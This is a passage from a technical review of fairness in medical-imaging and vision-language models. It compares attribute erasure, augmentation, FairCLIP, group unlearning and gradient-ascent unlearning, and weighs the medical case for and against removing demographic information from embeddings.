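e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Here the total must be at least 0.30, and A reaches that minimum with 0.15 for each sex. Parikh and colleagues discuss this bound and point out that one group may account for the whole total.

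They also connect the fairness measures to the two kinds of leakage test. An embedding that is independent of the attribute guarantees equal selection rates, and one with no conditional leakage guarantees equal error rates. Equal rates of either kind don't guarantee that the corresponding leakage is absent, as embedding B shows.

Their experiments support this. They removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer, which made the difference in prevalence unusually large. The table gives the gaps between groups after this removal. The X-ray task is to detect oedema, or fluid in the lungs.

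| Training | Census: selection gap | Census: error gap | X-rays: selection gap | X-rays: error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Same distribution overall | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Same distribution for each task label | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Hiding the attribute overall made the error gap six times as large on the Dutch census data but halved it on the X-rays. Removal was less complete on the X-rays, where a probe still scored 0.62, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that many reported benefits of removal come from methods that only partly succeed. But on the X-rays, ordinary training over- or underestimated risk by almost the same amount in both sexes, and matching the distributions raised the difference from 0.01 to 0.10 overall and to 0.07 within each task label. A doctor who reads the score as a probability would be misled more for one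 sex than for the other.

### A model that sees more than radiologists do

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined CheXzero, a model initialised from CLIP's weights and trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They chose 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race. A logistic regression on CheXzero's features identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, identified sex fairly well, age much less well and race barely better than by guessing.

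CheXzero diagnosed three conditions on 666 X-rays about as well as radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the share of ill patients it missed varied more between groups than the share radiologists missed. Yang and colleagues also tested it for 48 findings on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The gap in the share of cases missed between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. Some findings appeared in little more than 100 images, so the largest gaps are based on very few patients.

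These results show that strong encoding and unequal errors occur together, but not that one causes the other. On the largest dataset, CheXzero missed illness most often in the groups it least often wrongly called ill. This suggests that it is biased towards predicting "healthy" for some groups, such as the young, rather than simply reading their X-rays less well. If so, adjusting the threshold for each group might remove part of the gap without changing the embedding.

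Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite of removal by stating the patient's group in the text prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and the "no finding" label, but not for pneumonia.

### Erasing or obscuring the attribute

The LEACE experiment by Askari and Golnari is a more direct test, because it compares decisions before and after erasure. The table shows how much more often classifiers using BiomedCLIP embeddings called sick patients healthy in each group than in the reference group.

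| Group | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| 80 and over | −0.027 | 0.035 |
| Black patients, compared with White | 0.095 | 0.044 |

AUROC fell by about 0.02. Results for the under-40s improved in all three training runs, but the confidence interval for the change by race included zero.

A classifier that can infer a patient's age can use the fact that young people are more often healthy, and so miss more illness among them. Erasing age would weaken this effect, but it would also make the classifier less likely to flag illness in older patients, which could explain why the gap for the over-80s changed sign. Similarly, hiding the attribute in embedding A leads the classifier to miss more cases among men, the group with more illness.

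The improvement was smaller with the encoder RAD-DINO. After LEACE, a small neural network could still predict age fairly well with RAD-DINO, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for BiomedCLIP. This fits the idea that removing age narrowed the gap, but two encoders are too few to establish it.

Distorting the training images can also obscure an attribute. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, sheared, shrank and warped chest X-rays, then trained new networks on them. They used ordinary training on labelled images, with no forget set or reversed gradient. They trained some networks to recognise race, age or sex and others to detect ten radiological findings. The first column of figures gives the range across groups.

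| Attribute | AUROC for recognising it | Gap in diagnostic error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.94–0.95 → 0.71–0.83 | 0.055 → 0.052 |
| Age | 0.80–0.97 → 0.58–0.84 | 0.208 → 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.992 → 0.986 | 0.027 → 0.021 |

Wang and colleagues report these changes as reductions in disparity of 5%, 14% and 22%, but the intervals are far too wide to support that precision. For race, the interval for the gap was 0.010 to 0.100 before unlearning and 0.007 to 0.097 after. Gaps in diagnostic AUROC widened slightly for age and sex.

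The pattern also fits poorly with the theory that the distortion works by hiding demographics. The error gap for sex fell by the largest percentage even though sex remained almost perfectly recognisable, while the gap for race fell by the smallest even though race became much harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues also took a network trained on normal images and, without retraining it, averaged its predictions over 12 distorted copies of each test image. That reduced the racial gap to 0.047, more than retraining did, so some of the benefit may come from averaging.

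Training that separates the attribute from the diagnosis has given more encouraging results. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) learns one representation for disease and another for demographics, and penalises correlation between them. The gap in error rates was 10.9 points with the full method and 17.7 points without the correlation penalty. AdFair-CLIP, which reverses the gradient of an attribute classifier, also narrowed the gaps in diagnosis.

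### Bringing the groups' scores closer together

FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to make CLIP fairer by matching its similarity scores across groups. It keeps the normal contrastive loss and adds a penalty:

L = L_CLIP + λ Σ_a d(scores of everyone, scores of group a)

The scores are the similarities between images and their own captions. The function d is the Sinkhorn distance, which measures how much one set of scores would have to shift to match another. The method is a useful test of the common assumption that bringing groups closer together inside a model makes its decisions fairer, even though it involves no sign reversal.

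Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the experiments on 10,000 eye scans with clinical notes. They trained on 7,000 scans and tested on 2,000, and the model diagnosed glaucoma by comparing each scan with "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". As intended, the penalty reduced the distance for Asian patients from about 4,800 after ordinary fine-tuning to 29 after FairCLIP, and for Black patients from about 12,200 to 31.

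The decisions did not improve in the same way. Each pair of numbers below compares ordinary fine-tuning with FairCLIP trained for that attribute, with gaps in percentage points.

| Attribute | Selection gap | Error gap | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.8 → 11.8 | 12.1 → 14.9 | 0.701 → 0.663 |
| Gender | 3.0 → 5.7 | 6.2 → 9.4 | 0.701 → 0.657 |
| Ethnicity | 11.4 → 5.5 | 16.1 → 11.4 | 0.701 → 0.653 |
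| Language | 7.4 → 5.3 | 17.4 → 9.3 | 0.701 → 0.642 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the gaps varied so much between runs that few of these differences are reliable. The two apparent improvements, for ethnicity and language, also depend on estimates from few people, because about 96% of the patients were non-Hispanic and 97% preferred English. The model trained to equalise languages had smaller racial gaps than the model trained to equalise races, even though its racial distances were no smaller.

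Bakker and colleagues also found that Luo and colleagues' code did not match the published method. The code calculated similarities differently, rescaled each group's scores and chose the best model using the test set. A corrected version did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning for gender, with somewhat smaller gaps, but for race its AUROC fell to 0.595. A version of the method changed results very little on FairFace, where the task was to recognise gender.

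One likely reason for the failure is that the penalty equalises how well scans match their own clinical notes, while the diagnosis depends on which of two other sentences is closer to the scan. That comparison can differ between groups even when the note-matching scores have the same distribution in each. A penalty on the difference between the scan's similarities to the two diagnostic sentences, applied separately to sick and healthy patients, would address the error rates more directly.

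### Forgetting one group of people

Removing a group is different from removing an attribute, and it can shift errors in surprising ways. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* tried to make CLIP forget young women but still recognise young men, old women and old men, using three methods that involve no gradient training. *Prompt erasure* sets the text embedding for young women to zero. *Prompt reweighting* first adds part of that embedding to the embeddings for the other three groups, then sets it to zero. The third method leaves the encoder unchanged and projects one direction out of every image and text embedding. That direction is the difference between the average image embedding for young women and the average for everyone else.

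The accuracies below are percentages for the smallest of the three CLIP models, calculated from the averages, gaps and changes that the paper reports.

| | Young women | Old women | Young men | Old men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 25.8 | 92.4 | 45.4 |
| Prompt erasure | 0 | 97.0 | 93.3 | 45.4 |
| Prompt reweighting | 0 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| Projection | 64.3 | 25.9 | 62.6 | 11.0 |

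Old women have hardly gained anything useful in the second row, although the paper describes it as a transfer of accuracy from young women to old women. CLIP used to label most old women as young women. Once that label was gone, both groups had to be given another. If nearly all the young women were labeled "old woman", about 85% of the people with that label would be young.

The shift followed sex more than age because CLIP's average embeddings of young and old women are more similar (cosine similarity 0.945) than those of young women and young men (0.885). All three CLIP models showed the same shift. A developer could measure these similarities before unlearning to predict which group the shift will affect most.

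The paper's "demographic parity gap" measures the spread in accuracy between groups rather than in selection rates. It rose from 0.730 to 0.970 after prompt erasure, but completely forgetting any group reduces that group's accuracy to zero, which makes the gap equal to the best remaining group's accuracy. Projection reduced the gap to 0.534, mostly by making the model worse, and worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 11.0%.

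LEACE can equalise two average embeddings whatever the angle between them. The cosine similarity of 0.929 between the average embeddings of young women and of everyone else therefore does not show that complete linear erasure is impossible, as the paper claims it does. The remaining 64.3% accuracy on young women is weak evidence that the model still recognises them, because a classifier that answered "young woman" more often for everyone could score the same.

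The paper calls prompt erasure an analogue of gradient ascent but leaves gradient-based methods for future work. Reversing the gradient's sign could also change the image embeddings, so the errors might occur elsewhere.

### Gradient ascent as a remedy for bias

In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) tested gradient-based unlearning as a way to reduce bias. They used ordinary image classifiers instead of CLIP, so they reversed a classification loss rather than an alignment loss. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, using data with about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men. They then unlearned a biased part of the data, the forget set, with several methods. These included LoRA, which applies the reversed loss to small added matrices, and SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from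 those of a teacher model.

| Method | Reduction in selection gap, % | Reduction in error gap, % | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 94.2 |
| Retraining without the forget set | −29.6 | 1.5 | 92.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 97.4 | 98.1 | 50.9 |
| LoRA | −11.8 | 18.8 | 88.3 |
| SCRUB | 57.6 | −71.1 | 91.0 |

Gradient ascent almost eliminated both gaps but made the classifier nearly useless. The classifier was probably close to giving everyone the same answer, which would leave no gap in selection rates or error rates. Aylapuram and colleagues still rank gradient ascent first on their combined score, which gives accuracy and fairness a quarter of the weight of forgetting, privacy and speed.

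Retraining without the forget set (second row) is the usual target for unlearning, but here it widened the selection gap by 30% and left the error gap almost unchanged. Even an unlearning method that perfectly matched retraining would therefore not have made this classifier fairer. SCRUB narrowed the selection gap but widened the error gap, so a developer who reported only selection rates would have missed the harm.

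The results depended heavily on the kind of bias. When the classifier relied on how far away the bird was in a photograph, gradient ascent reduced the selection gap by 94% and the error gap by 42%, close to what retraining achieved. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 64.4%, but retraining lowered it just as much. When the bias came from a red square added to half of the bird images in CIFAR-10, gradient ascent widened both gaps by 9%, while retraining reduced them by 83%.

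None of these studies measures fairness after reversing the loss of an image-text encoder such as CLIP.

### The case for removal and the case against

One argument for removal is that it prevents a model from using the attribute as a shortcut. A model that treats young patients as healthy will do worse wherever young patients are sicker than in its training data. Sharma's comparisons of patients of the same age suggest that much of the accuracy lost when age is removed came from such shortcuts. Radiologists would be unlikely to notice a model relying on race, because they can hardly see race in an X-ray.

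Removal also limits misuse, whether or not it makes diagnoses fairer. Without it, a company that receives embeddings for one purpose could sort patients by race, even if the hospital never shared that information.

The main medical objection to removing the attribute is that some differences between groups are real. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) notes that some demographic variation reflects biology that a model should take into account. Breast cancer is an extreme case, since it is much rarer in men. Parikh and colleagues add that hiding the attribute within each diagnosis can hide severity. If women with a disease tend to arrive at hospital later and sicker than men, an embedding that makes ill women and ill men look alike gives the same representation to patients who need different treatment.

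Much of the disagreement is about what the attribute stands for. Yang and colleagues observe that demographics can help doctors choose between diagnoses but may not be a direct cause of conditions such as pneumonia or fractures. Whether a model should use them therefore depends on the disease and how doctors will use the model.

Another objection is that removal can make unequal errors harder to find. Three of Yang and colleagues' five X-ray collections don't record race. An auditor could train a probe on the other two, use it to estimate race in those three, and look for gaps in error rates. Successful removal would make this impossible. The estimates would be imperfect, though, and inferring race from data that omit it is what removal is meant to prevent. A hospital can avoid this conflict by keeping the attribute in a separate, protected record that auditors can use but recipients of the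 embeddings can't.

Parikh and colleagues accept that models often encode demographics more strongly than they need to. They recommend reducing this information to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions, rather than removing it entirely. For developers who only want fairer decisions, they also suggest adjusting the decision thresholds after training. This is much easier than retraining an encoder, but using a separate threshold for each group requires knowing each patient's group, and the embedding would reveal as much about demographics as before.
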